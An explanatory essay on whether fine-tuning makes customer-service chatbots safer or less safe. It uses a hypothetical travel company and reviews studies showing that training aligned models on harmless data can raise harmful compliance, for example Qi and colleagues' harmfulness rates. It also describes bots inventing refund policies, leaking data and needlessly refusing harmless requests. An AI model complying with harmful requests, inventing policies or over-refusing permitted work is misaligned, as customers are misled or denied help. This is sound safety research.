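# Whether fine-tuned language models can be trusted as company chatbots

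## How a company chatbot is built and what fine-tuning changes

A company chatbot answers customers' questions for a business in ordinary language. It tells them where a parcel is, for example, or whether they can change a ticket. Older chatbots picked their replies from a script. Newer ones run on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, called a token. This lets them answer questions the company didn't foresee, but they can also give answers the company wouldn't have approved.

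Some companies go further and fine-tune the model, which means training it on their own conversations or on material from their field. People disagree about how this affects safety. Some think it makes the chatbot safer, because the model learns the company's work and rules. Others think it weakens the safety that the model's developer built in. Still others think the dispute matters less than it seems, because safety should come from the system around the model. Judging between these views requires knowing the parts of a chatbot and which of them fine-tuning changes.

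### From pretrained model to support bot

Suppose a travel company, Merrow Travel, wants a bot to handle questions about bookings. The work begins well before Merrow is involved, when a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Meta trains a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The result, called a pretrained model, has learned a lot about airlines and refunds, but the developer hasn't yet trained it to help anyone. It may well respond to "How do I cancel my booking?" with four more questions, because many web pages list such questions together. If a prompt contains the opening of a guide to forging a visa, the model may continue the guide.

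*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between the aim of pretraining and what people want from an assistant, which is to follow instructions and be helpful, truthful and harmless. Developers narrow the gap with more training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This work includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them well. The developer then releases the resulting aligned model for chat.

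Merrow rents an aligned model and could launch a chatbot the same afternoon by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The prompt might be "You are Merrow's support assistant. Answer only questions about bookings. Never promise a refund." The model receives these instructions together with the customer's message and predicts a reply based on both.

But Merrow's fares and cancellation rules fill hundreds of pages and change every month, so Merrow adds retrieval. When a customer asks whether she can cancel a flight to Lisbon, search software looks through Merrow's documents, picks the passages that seem relevant and adds them to her question. The model then has the cancellation rule when it writes its reply. When the rule changes, Merrow edits the document, and the bot has the new rule from then on.

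Filters, which are separate models or rules, check both the customer's messages and the model's draft replies. One might look for attempts to trick the bot, and another might hold back a reply that contains a card number. Finally, Merrow hands a conversation to staff when the customer asks for a person, when a large sum is at stake, or when a filter detects signs of distress.

None of these parts changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine which token the model predicts, so the aligned model stays as its developer released it. The system prompt and retrieval change the model's input, while filters and handover mostly change what happens around the model.

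Task fine-tuning changes the model's weights or, in the cheaper form described below, adds new ones. Merrow would collect a few hundred past conversations that its staff handled well, and the provider would train the aligned model further on them. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which Amazon makes a separate copy of the model for the customer and gives no one else access to it. Merrow's training therefore cannot affect other companies' chatbots.

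A company may have reasons to fine-tune a model even if a prompt and some documents already produce a working chatbot. Microsoft's list includes tone in customer service chatbots, shorter prompts, faster replies, and the chance to make a small, cheap model do one job as well as a large one. Microsoft also notes that the company pays to train and host its own model, and may have to repeat the work whenever its data change or a new base model comes out. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to teach a chatbot Merrow's cancellation rules, and is better suited to teaching it how to speak to customers whose flights have just been cancelled.

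### What the training optimises

Each training example has three parts: a system prompt, a customer's message and the reply that the company wants. Qi and colleagues write the aim of fine-tuning on such examples as

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ is the weights of the aligned model, and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples, numbered by i, has a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target reply aᵢ. The probability that the changed model assigns to the target reply, given the system prompt and user message, is p. Training searches for the Δθ that makes the sum as small as possible.

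The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a small penalty. If the model gives Merrow's preferred reply a probability of 1 in 100, the penalty is about 4.6. At 1 in 2 it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. So training gradually raises, token by token, the chance that the model writes what Merrow's staff wrote. Merrow hopes the model will then write similar replies to customers who are not in the file.

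Every term in that sum comes from a Merrow example, so nothing in it rewards the model for still refusing to explain how to forge a visa unless Merrow includes examples of such refusals. The same weights produce the refusal and the booking advice, and Qi and colleagues consider it possible that a change made for one will disturb the other. They report that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples contain no harmful requests or answers.

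The probability also depends on the system prompt, so Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* instructs customers to run the finished model with the same system prompt they trained it on, and warns that it may not perform as expected with another. The guide's sample data train a bot to be factual but sarcastic. When a user asks about the biggest ocean, the target reply names the Pacific and adds a remark about small ponds. A few examples like this can teach the model a sarcastic tone but not geography, which it had already learned before fine-tuning.

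Microsoft accepts a minimum of 10 examples but considers that too few to influence replies noticeably, and recommends hundreds or thousands. (Qi and colleagues found 10 to be plenty when the examples were harmful.)

In full fine-tuning, Δθ can change every weight in the model, which is expensive. Microsoft instead uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves these fixed and trains two thin matrices beside a large one. Multiplying the thin pair gives a matrix of the same shape as the large one, and the model adds the two. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a thin pair of rank 8 (the rank is the width of the thin side) holds 65,536, under half of one per cent as many. The model's replies still change because it computes with the sum, so fixing the original weights is not a safeguard. The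 benefit is that Merrow can remove the thin matrices to get the aligned model back.

How far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point depends largely on two settings, the number of epochs and the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, so in three epochs the model goes through each example three times. The learning rate sets how much the model's weights change at each step. If either setting is too high, the model can overfit, which means it picks up quirks of the training examples and does worse on new conversations. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* suggests cutting the epochs by one or two if replies become less varied than expected, and raising the learning rate if training does not settle. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples and leaving the settings alone the first time.

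During training, Microsoft shows the customer the loss (the penalty above) and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. Both measure how closely the model's output matches the company's own examples. They can keep improving while the bot gets worse at handling the forged visa, and a customer who watches only these figures will not notice.

### How answers go wrong

An adverse answer is any answer that harms or misleads a user or someone else. Merrow's bot could give several kinds.

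- It could help with a harmful request. A customer asks how to travel on a cousin's passport, and the bot explains which checks to avoid.
- It could invent a policy. The bot promises a full refund to anyone who cancels within 90 days of booking, and Merrow has no such rule.
- It could answer an out-of-scope question, one outside the job that Merrow gave it. A customer asks where to put his savings and the bot recommends airline shares.
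- It could leak customer data. The bot gives one customer another's phone number, because retrieval returned the wrong record or because Merrow left such details in the training conversations.
- It could give bad advice to a vulnerable person. A traveller stuck abroad writes that her insulin has run out, and the bot tells her to wait for Thursday's flight.

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests, such as a customer's question about whether he may pack a kitchen knife in his hold luggage. A bot that refused every message would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests but would be useless. The refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines, therefore means little unless we know which requests were in the test.

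These faults have different causes, so a remedy for one can leave the others unfixed. A developer can train a model to refuse help with a forged passport, but can't train it on Merrow's refund rules, which the developer has never seen. Tests can also cover one fault and miss another. Qi and colleagues drew their 330 test instructions from 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. This kind of test can show that a bot has become more likely to write malware, but it wasn't designed to detect a made-up refund.

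### Two comparisons under one name

"Does fine-tuning make a model safer?" is two questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about the other.

Asking what fine-tuning changes can mean comparing an aligned model with the pretrained model it came from. The developer does this training, and much of it aims at safety. Anthropic uses "fine-tuned" in this sense when it writes that its model Claude "has already been fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant". The question can also mean comparing a task-tuned model with the aligned model that the company started from. The company does this training, usually so that the model answers booking questions in the right tone.

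Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model gives harmful answers to 80 of 100 harmful requests, the aligned model to 2, and Merrow's tuned version to 10. Merrow's version gives 70 fewer harmful answers than the pretrained model but five times as many as the aligned model, so someone could truthfully report that fine-tuning reduced harmful answers or that it increased them. Merrow needs the comparison with the aligned model, because its alternative to tuning is to use that model unchanged, not to put a pretrained model in front of customers.

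The terms for the model that gets fine-tuned can be confusing. Many researchers use "base model" for a pretrained model. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses it for the model before the customer's changes, which in the experiments it describes was an aligned one. The brief reports that several popular harmless datasets led models to answer "significantly more harmful requests than the base model". This compares the tuned models with an aligned model, so it does not show that they do worse than models with no safety training. Microsoft defines fine-tuning as adapting a "pretrained" model, though many of the models it offers for tuning have already been trained for chat.

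### Who fine-tunes in late 2026

Merrow may well never fine-tune a model, which would mostly fit the providers' advice. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide starts with tests of the bot's output, then moves to clear instructions and relevant context in the prompt, which "may be all you need", and then to fine-tuning for some uses. Google Cloud also recommends starting with prompts and moving to fine-tuning if required. Microsoft's training course advises customers to begin with the prompt "to guide the model's behavior" and then add retrieval.

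Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a blog post arguing for fine-tuning, says instead that prompts and retrieval are powerful but "do not change model behavior". That is true only if behaviour means the model's weights, because a system prompt changes what a bot writes. Critics of relying on prompts do point out that instructions alone leave gaps.

Fine-tuning has also become harder to buy. In January 2024 Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering it to customers or planning to. OpenAI is now closing its service. It stopped accepting new users on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. A tuned model stops working when its base model shuts down, and GPT-4.1, one of the last that customers can tune, shuts down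 on 14 January. A company that tunes it in the first days of January will ordinarily be able to use the result for little more than a week. For new work OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not on its list of tunable models.

Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, the interface customers' software uses to call the model, though it invites interested customers to ask. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku. The other models listed were Amazon's own and several of Meta's Llama models. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave 23 August 2026 as the shutdown date for the same Claude model on Google's platform.

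Google Cloud still offers several kinds of fine-tuning for its own Gemini models. Supervised fine-tuning is the method in the formula above, and Google's current sample code for it uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. In preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several replies to each prompt and is trained to favour those that score well on a measure the customer has chosen.

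As of May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a few open models, such as Llama 3.3, for fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in private preview. That list may have shrunk, since Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to retire in October. A company can also download an open model and tune it on its own machines, where no provider's retirement schedule applies.

The number of company chatbots that run on fine-tuned models is hard to establish. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote that "hundreds" of customers had used fine-tuned versions of these two popular models. That figure covers only one provider and two models, but it gives little reason to think that every company with a chatbot has fine-tuned its own model.

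Sometimes the supplier does the fine-tuning. *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry* (AliciaFrame, 2025) describes how Decagon AI fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for its customer service agents and got better accuracy and much faster replies. If Merrow bought its bot from a firm like that, it could be running a fine-tuned model without having trained it, and would have to ask the supplier to find out.

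## The view that fine-tuning makes a chatbot safer

The case for fine-tuning is much like the case for training staff. A new agent at Merrow gets a manual, but she learns most of the job from seeing how experienced colleagues dealt with real customers, including what to tell someone who has missed a connection, what to decline, and when to fetch a manager. A system prompt is like the manual. It can forbid the bot to promise a refund, but it can't list every sentence that a hopeful customer will take as a promise, such as "I'm sure they'll sort that out for you." Fine-tuning on a few hundred good replies may teach the bot to avoid such sentences better than the rule does.

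A tuned model should also go off topic less often, which gives it fewer chances to say something Merrow would regret. An aligned model will talk about airline shares with anyone who asks. If the training examples keep to bookings, and show a polite refusal or a handover when a customer changes the subject, the tuned model should learn to handle other off-topic requests the same way. Merrow can also add its own worst cases to the training file.

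Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes a case where training on examples corrected behaviour that fixed rules did not cover. Liu tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, to help more than 80 financial advisers look up clients' accounts. During training, an automatic checker penalised the model for breaking rules such as the ban on guaranteeing returns. When asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals, the model gave the figure, $500,000, but added that she might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. The checker did not penalise this reply, but compliance officers objected to it. They compared pairs of replies, and Liu trained the model on about 2,000 of their preferences. After that, the model gave only the amount and the period.

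Liu reports that the share of answers that broke the rules fell from 12 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The same training at first led to a needless refusal rate of 8 per cent, which Liu cut to 1.5 per cent by adding about 300 pairs that favoured a helpful reply over an overcautious one. The users were professionals who could often spot a bad answer, so the result may not carry over to customers, who often can't.

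### Early evidence, 2021 to 2023

The idea that a few good examples can change a model's behaviour is older than ChatGPT. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and chose eight sensitive topics. For each topic they wrote the position they wanted the model to take, for example that attractiveness is subjective. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Only 10 of the questions covered topics the model had handled badly, and the other 70 covered general matters, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

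To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, the researchers also tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered 40 new questions three times. An automatic scorer estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic, and three people who didn't know which model had written it rated how well it matched the intended position. Among the largest models, the untuned one had the highest average toxicity score and the one trained on the 80 answers had the lowest, with the control in between. The human ratings also improved, with larger gains in larger models.

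Some bad answers remained after fine-tuning, though the averages don't show how many. Solaiman and Dennison also had the models complete phrases such as "She was very" hundreds of times, and noted the most common descriptive words. The smaller tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. Tuned models stopped producing a common slur for Jewish people but began repeating a stereotype about their intelligence.

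Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used far more than 80 examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to some 13,000 training prompts and ranked the model's replies to 33,000 prompts. A second model learned to predict the rankings. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce replies that this second model scored highly, and named the result InstructGPT.

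One of their measures resembles the work of a company chatbot. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text supplied, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The contractors also judged its replies more appropriate for a customer assistant. The drop in made-up information is large, but a rate of one answer in five would probably still be too high for an airline chatbot explaining cancellation rules.

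When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when prompted for toxic output, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following prompts, which helps a company with a good system prompt but can also help a customer who wants toxic output.

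Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement in bias. They also noticed that InstructGPT tended to go along with false premises. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, though it added that no hard evidence supported them. A customer who asks Merrow's bot how to claim "your 90-day refund" is also asking a question with a false premise, perhaps unintentionally.

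By 2023 the figures looked far better. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) compares a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, Llama 2-Chat. For the largest model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.6 per cent to 0.01 per cent. On a standard set of questions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50 to 64 per cent, so more than a third were still untruthful or uninformative.

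The near-zero figure for toxicity comes from a single set of prompts, ToxiGen, which *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) used to build new tests of the same models. Other prompts do draw out toxic replies. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024), the largest Llama 2-Chat again had the lowest toxicity score of the models compared, but the score was 17.9. The two tests measure toxicity differently, so their scores can't be compared exactly, but they do show that a bot can pass one toxicity test almost perfectly and still produce plenty of toxic output on another.

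### What later training can undo

All of these gains are over a pretrained model. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, also tested the effect of training an aligned model further, and used the same test for both comparisons. They gave each model 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from a standard collection, 1,000 that were severely toxic, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. A classifier then judged whether each reply, cut off at 50 tokens, was hateful.

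They did the further training on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and replies from the company Databricks, with no intentionally toxic material. They used LoRA and went through the data once. The shares of toxic replies were as follows.

| Model | Pretrained | Aligned by its developer | Tuned again on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
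| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' training reduced toxic output in all four models that have a public pretrained version. Meta had reported effectively no toxic output on ToxiGen for the smallest Llama 2-Chat, but the model gave toxic replies to 6.3 per cent of these prompts. On the 100 prompts about gender, it gave 15 toxic replies, compared with 7 from the pretrained model.

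Training on Dolly then raised toxic output in five of the six models. The sixth, Llama-2-7B, improved slightly, but the change could be due to chance. Gemma-2B ended up giving more toxic replies than its pretrained version, so a short run of training on harmless data more than reversed the reduction in toxicity from Google's tuning.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had tuned and shared online. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B gave toxic replies to 2.4 per cent of the prompts (about 58), compared with 1.1 per cent (about 26) for the aligned model. A German-language version of Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same as the original. The researchers couldn't see exactly how the makers had trained these models, and none of the makers had published a safety test.

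Supporters of training a chatbot for one job can fairly answer that Dolly was the wrong data. It is used to train models to follow instructions in general, and Databricks didn't design it to train a chatbot to recognize requests outside its job.

### Training a bot to stay on topic

*CantTalkAboutThis*, by Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024), describes a dataset for training chatbots to stay on topic. The team had GPT-4 Turbo invent 60 scenarios, such as booking a flight, in each of nine fields, including health, banking and travel. For each scenario, a model wrote a detailed system prompt and two conversations that kept to it, for a total of 1,080 conversations. It then added five distractors to each conversation, which are messages meant to pull the bot off topic. For instance, after the bot confirms a flight number, the customer asks how to get a pilot's licence. The target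 reply to every distractor was the same short apology, explaining that the bot could only answer questions related to the scenario.

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had already been through alignment training, so this is the comparison Merrow needs. They left banking out of the training data and then tested the model on it, to see whether the training carried over to a new field.

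The training carried over well to banking. The model turned away 23 per cent of the banking distractors before training and 99 per cent afterwards, while still answering nearly all the legitimate questions. GPT-4 Turbo, with the same system prompts but no extra training, turned away 74 per cent. This is good evidence that tuning can improve on a prompt alone, at least with the models of that time. Current models may follow a system prompt better and gain less from tuning.

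People wrote harder distractors than GPT-4 Turbo did. Two dialogue experts wrote new ones for 20 of the banking conversations, and the tuned model caught 75 per cent of them, up from 10 per cent before tuning. GPT-4 Turbo's distractors mostly changed the subject completely. A person is more likely to follow a confirmed flight to Miami with a question about the best beaches there, which is out of scope for a booking bot but doesn't feel like a change of subject. Nearly all the models also did worse as conversations grew longer.

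A second version, trained on data from the open model Mixtral, caught 95 per cent of the human distractors, but about a fifth of its refusals were to legitimate customer questions. The scoring may also somewhat overstate the models' performance. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a bot that apologised and then answered anyway could have been counted as refusing.

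Staying on topic is also a different skill from refusing harmful requests. "How do I travel on my cousin's passport?" is a question about travel, so a travel bot may well treat it as on topic. Sreedhar and colleagues do report some gains beyond the behaviour they trained. The model's score on a test of following rules in games and security scenarios rose from 0.50 to 0.69. When asked to label messages as safe or unsafe, it got 97 per cent of a set of critical risks right, which was better than GPT-4. But a model can label a request correctly and still comply when a customer makes it.

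The effect probably depends on the make-up of the data. About one in nine customer messages in the NVIDIA test conversations calls for a refusal. Merrow's archive of well-handled bookings is likely to contain far fewer, because customers rarely ask an airline agent questions that call for one, such as questions about pilot's licences. A company that wanted the same effect would have to write such examples itself.

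### Results from companies that train their own models

Some suppliers of customer-service bots now train their own models and publish results. These self-reported figures mostly measure whether the bot solved the customer's problem.

The best-known supplier is Intercom, which has since renamed itself Fin, as Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* notes. Its bot used to write answers with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026 the company replaced Sonnet with Apex 1.0, a model it had trained on its own customer-service data. Nearly all the bot's English chats and emails moved to Apex, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*.

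According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1 per cent of customers' issues without human help, compared with 71.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 69.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fin advertises the two-point gap as a "2.8% higher resolution rate", which is the relative difference. Intercom also said Apex produced 65 per cent fewer hallucinations, or invented statements, than Sonnet 4.6. Fin reports that the newer Apex 2.0 produces 16.5 per cent fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0.

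Fewer invented answers would matter a great deal to Merrow. But a 65 per cent cut could mean a fall from 20 per cent of answers to 7, or from 2 per cent to 0.7, and Apex's developer doesn't give the starting rate. It also compares Apex with rival models rather than with the open model Apex was built on, which it declined to name to VentureBeat, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from fine-tuning.

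A resolution rate can also hide harm, since a customer who believes a chatbot's false promise of a refund may leave satisfied. The published figures include no test of harmful requests, although Fin's AI group lists automated red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) among its research areas. Fin also uses a separate model, rather than relying on Apex alone, to decide whether a conversation should go to staff, and reports that this model is over 98 per cent accurate.

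Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, do report results for the model they started from. At the company Kasisto, they built a chatbot model for banks from the aligned version of Google's Gemma 3. Their training data included nearly 18,000 examples in which the retrieved documents were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, and the target reply was "I don't know".

On 258 test questions from three institutions, the tuned model gave that reply 12 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the untuned Gemma 3 and 20.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. An automatic judge rated the tuned model's answers 6.2 out of 10 and Gemma's 5.7.

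Two other measures got worse. Citation quality fell from 80.2 to 73.1 out of 100, which Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute to the untuned model's tendency to cite many passages, relevant or not. The other measure, which combines how many of the model's answers were correct with how many answerable questions it answered, fell from 0.964 to 0.936. The fine-tuned model's extra caution therefore probably led it to decline some questions that the documents could have answered.

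The model has also done well with real customers. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it resolved a share of queries 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 did at a large American institution, over seven months and 3,297 interactions. Backbase, which supplies software to banks, published that result, and it again measures queries resolved.

### Whether the gains add up to a safer chatbot

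The early studies show only that training can make a pretrained model safer. NVIDIA and Kasisto improved models that were already aligned, mainly in the behaviour their examples demonstrated. Hawkins and colleagues, by contrast, trained aligned models on data unrelated to safety and then tested them for harm, and most of the models got worse. Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

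Training on booking conversations makes good booking replies more likely, but it doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. A model that could explain how to forge a visa before the training can probably still do so if a customer phrases the request the right way. A narrow job leaves less room for error only to the extent that the model learns to decline everything else, and the tuned NVIDIA model still missed a quarter of the distractors that people wrote. Merrow could add examples of refusing harmful requests to its training file, but any gain in safety would then come from those examples rather than the booking conversations.

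Fine-tuning could still reduce the total number of adverse answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Merrow's bot receives 10,000 messages a month and that 100 of them ask for something harmful. The aligned model invents a policy in 3 per cent of its 9,900 ordinary replies and helps with 2 of the harmful requests, for a total of 299 adverse answers. The fine-tuned model invents a policy in 1 per cent of its ordinary replies and helps with 10 of the harmful requests, for a total of 109.

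Most of Merrow's customers would be better off with the tuned version, even though five times as many harmful requests succeed. Whether it is safer depends on how much worse a forged visa is than a refund the chatbot made up, and Merrow can't compare the two risks without measuring how often each happens. To do that, it would have to give the same harmful requests to the aligned model and its own version, under the same system prompt. Fin's published figures don't include this comparison, and neither do those of Katerenchuk and colleagues, who measured answer quality, speed, and whether the model admits that it doesn't know.

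## The view that fine-tuning for a harmless task weakens safety

Merrow's bot, as released by its developer, refuses to explain how to travel on a cousin's passport. Merrow then trains it on a few hundred conversations about baggage and refunds. According to the view in this section, Merrow can't assume the bot will still refuse, even though the company meant no harm and put nothing harmful in the training file.

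Qi and colleagues argue that even "impeccable" safety training may not last once a customer fine-tunes the model. Their example is a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students. The company relies on the original safety training and takes no precautions of its own, and the tutor begins to produce harmful material unrelated to schoolwork. The researchers conclude that such a company should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, which would be difficult for a business such as a travel agency.

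The view is still current. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026) that aligned models are "known to suffer degradation in refusal behavior" after training for a specific field, even on harmless data.

On this view, safety training does not reliably survive later training, so a company that hasn't tested its tuned model doesn't know how safe it is. The view doesn't imply that every tuned model becomes less safe, so a few that stay as safe as before would not refute it. Nor does it imply that a tuned model is as unsafe as a pretrained one.

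### The 2023 experiment

Most later work refers to an experiment by Qi and colleagues on two aligned models. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, on their own machines. The training data were Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and replies, and Dolly, the Databricks set that Hawkins and colleagues later used to test for toxicity. They trained each model on the data once. For Llama-2 they used Meta's recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain the results.

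The researchers gave each model their 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of the 11 categories, before and after training and under the same system prompt. The table gives each model's harmfulness rate, the share of replies that GPT-4 scored 5 for full compliance, with the number of replies in brackets.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
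| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% (18) | 31.8% (105) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% (15) | 23.9% (79) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% (1) | 16.1% (53) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% (2) | 12.1% (40) |

The rate rose sharply in all four cases. It also rose, from zero to 18.8 per cent, when the researchers connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on instructions about pictures. Even so, the models kept much of their safety training. After Alpaca, Llama-2 still stopped short of full compliance with 277 of the 330 instructions, and its average score was 1.79, where 1 is a clear refusal. (Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do so far more thoroughly by training it on a few examples chosen for the purpose.)

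The tuned models also remained good at ordinary tasks, so a company that tested only how well its new bot did its job would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Training settings affected how much safety the models lost. In further runs on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and reduced the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each change to its weights) from 128 to as few as 16. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, possibly because the changes to the weights were larger and less steady. More passes through the training data didn't always lead to more harmful answers, and the researchers think this is because an overfitted model gets worse at writing answers of every kind, including harmful ones.

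Merrow might change these settings for reasons unrelated to safety. If the bot's replies still sounded stiff after the first attempt, Merrow could reasonably try raising the learning rate. The bot might then sound friendlier and also refuse less often, and Merrow would notice only the friendlier tone.

The damage varied across the 11 categories. Requests about malware, economic harm (such as gambling and pyramid-style selling), fraud and political campaigning were among the worst affected in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers may have included fewer examples from these categories in their safety training, or that the cause may lie in the pretraining text. Fraud is probably the most worrying category for a travel company, since it covers things like forged documents and false refund claims. An average over all 11 categories could therefore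 understate the risk to Merrow.

### Newer models trained for a field

Both models in that experiment are now old, and Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets that don't prepare a model for a particular job. Later studies are closer to what a company would do. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, though the loss of safety was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

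Medicine has received the most attention. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow medical ethics in Japanese. They had language models write questions that invited a breach of each of 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, such as those on informed consent and end-of-life care. They then used other prompts to turn the questions into conversations that approach the harmful request in stages. In one, the user starts with an academic question, moves to creative writing, and finally asks for the harmful content outright. The test has 2,345 conversations of three messages each. Two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

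Most of the 22 models in the test differ from one another in too many ways to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The exceptions are two medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, which their maker built from the general models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 on average and its medical version 4.50, while Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85.

The larger model lost more, which counts against the idea that only the smallest models are fragile. But both medical models come from one maker, so this is evidence about only one company's training. The automatic scores are also imprecise. When people rated 327 of the replies, their scores differed from the automatic ones by 1.5 points on average, which is more than the gap between the two smaller models. Random errors should largely cancel out over some 7,000 replies per model, but any consistent preference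 the judges had for one model's style would not. The weak results don't seem to be due to the use of Japanese, since all six medical models in the study did even worse in English.

A medical chatbot can also fail patients who ask for nothing harmful. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical conversations and exam questions. They gave both models cases written as tidy notes, then the same cases with the kinds of complications real patients bring.

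In one set of 40 cases, the patient contradicted the medical findings, for example by denying drinking when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. Qwen3-8B judged 33 of the tidy versions correctly, but reversed 9 of those judgments (27.3 per cent) when the patient contradicted the evidence. The fine-tuned model judged 28 correctly and reversed 14 (50 per cent).

Those percentages overstate the gap because they leave out cases that a model got wrong at first and right later. With those cases included, the original model was right on 26 of the 40 contradictory patients and the tuned model on 20. A difference of six cases is worth taking seriously, but a larger test could show a smaller difference or none.

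Shen and colleagues also wrote 40 pairs of cases with the same medical content but patients who differed in sex, age, or whether they lived in the country or a city. The tuned model extracted noticeably different facts from the two versions in 13 pairs, compared with 6 for the original model, and the study's fairness index fell from 0.850 to 0.675. The tuned model improved slightly on one measure, extracting more information from emotional accounts, but both models did so badly on it that the gain hardly matters.

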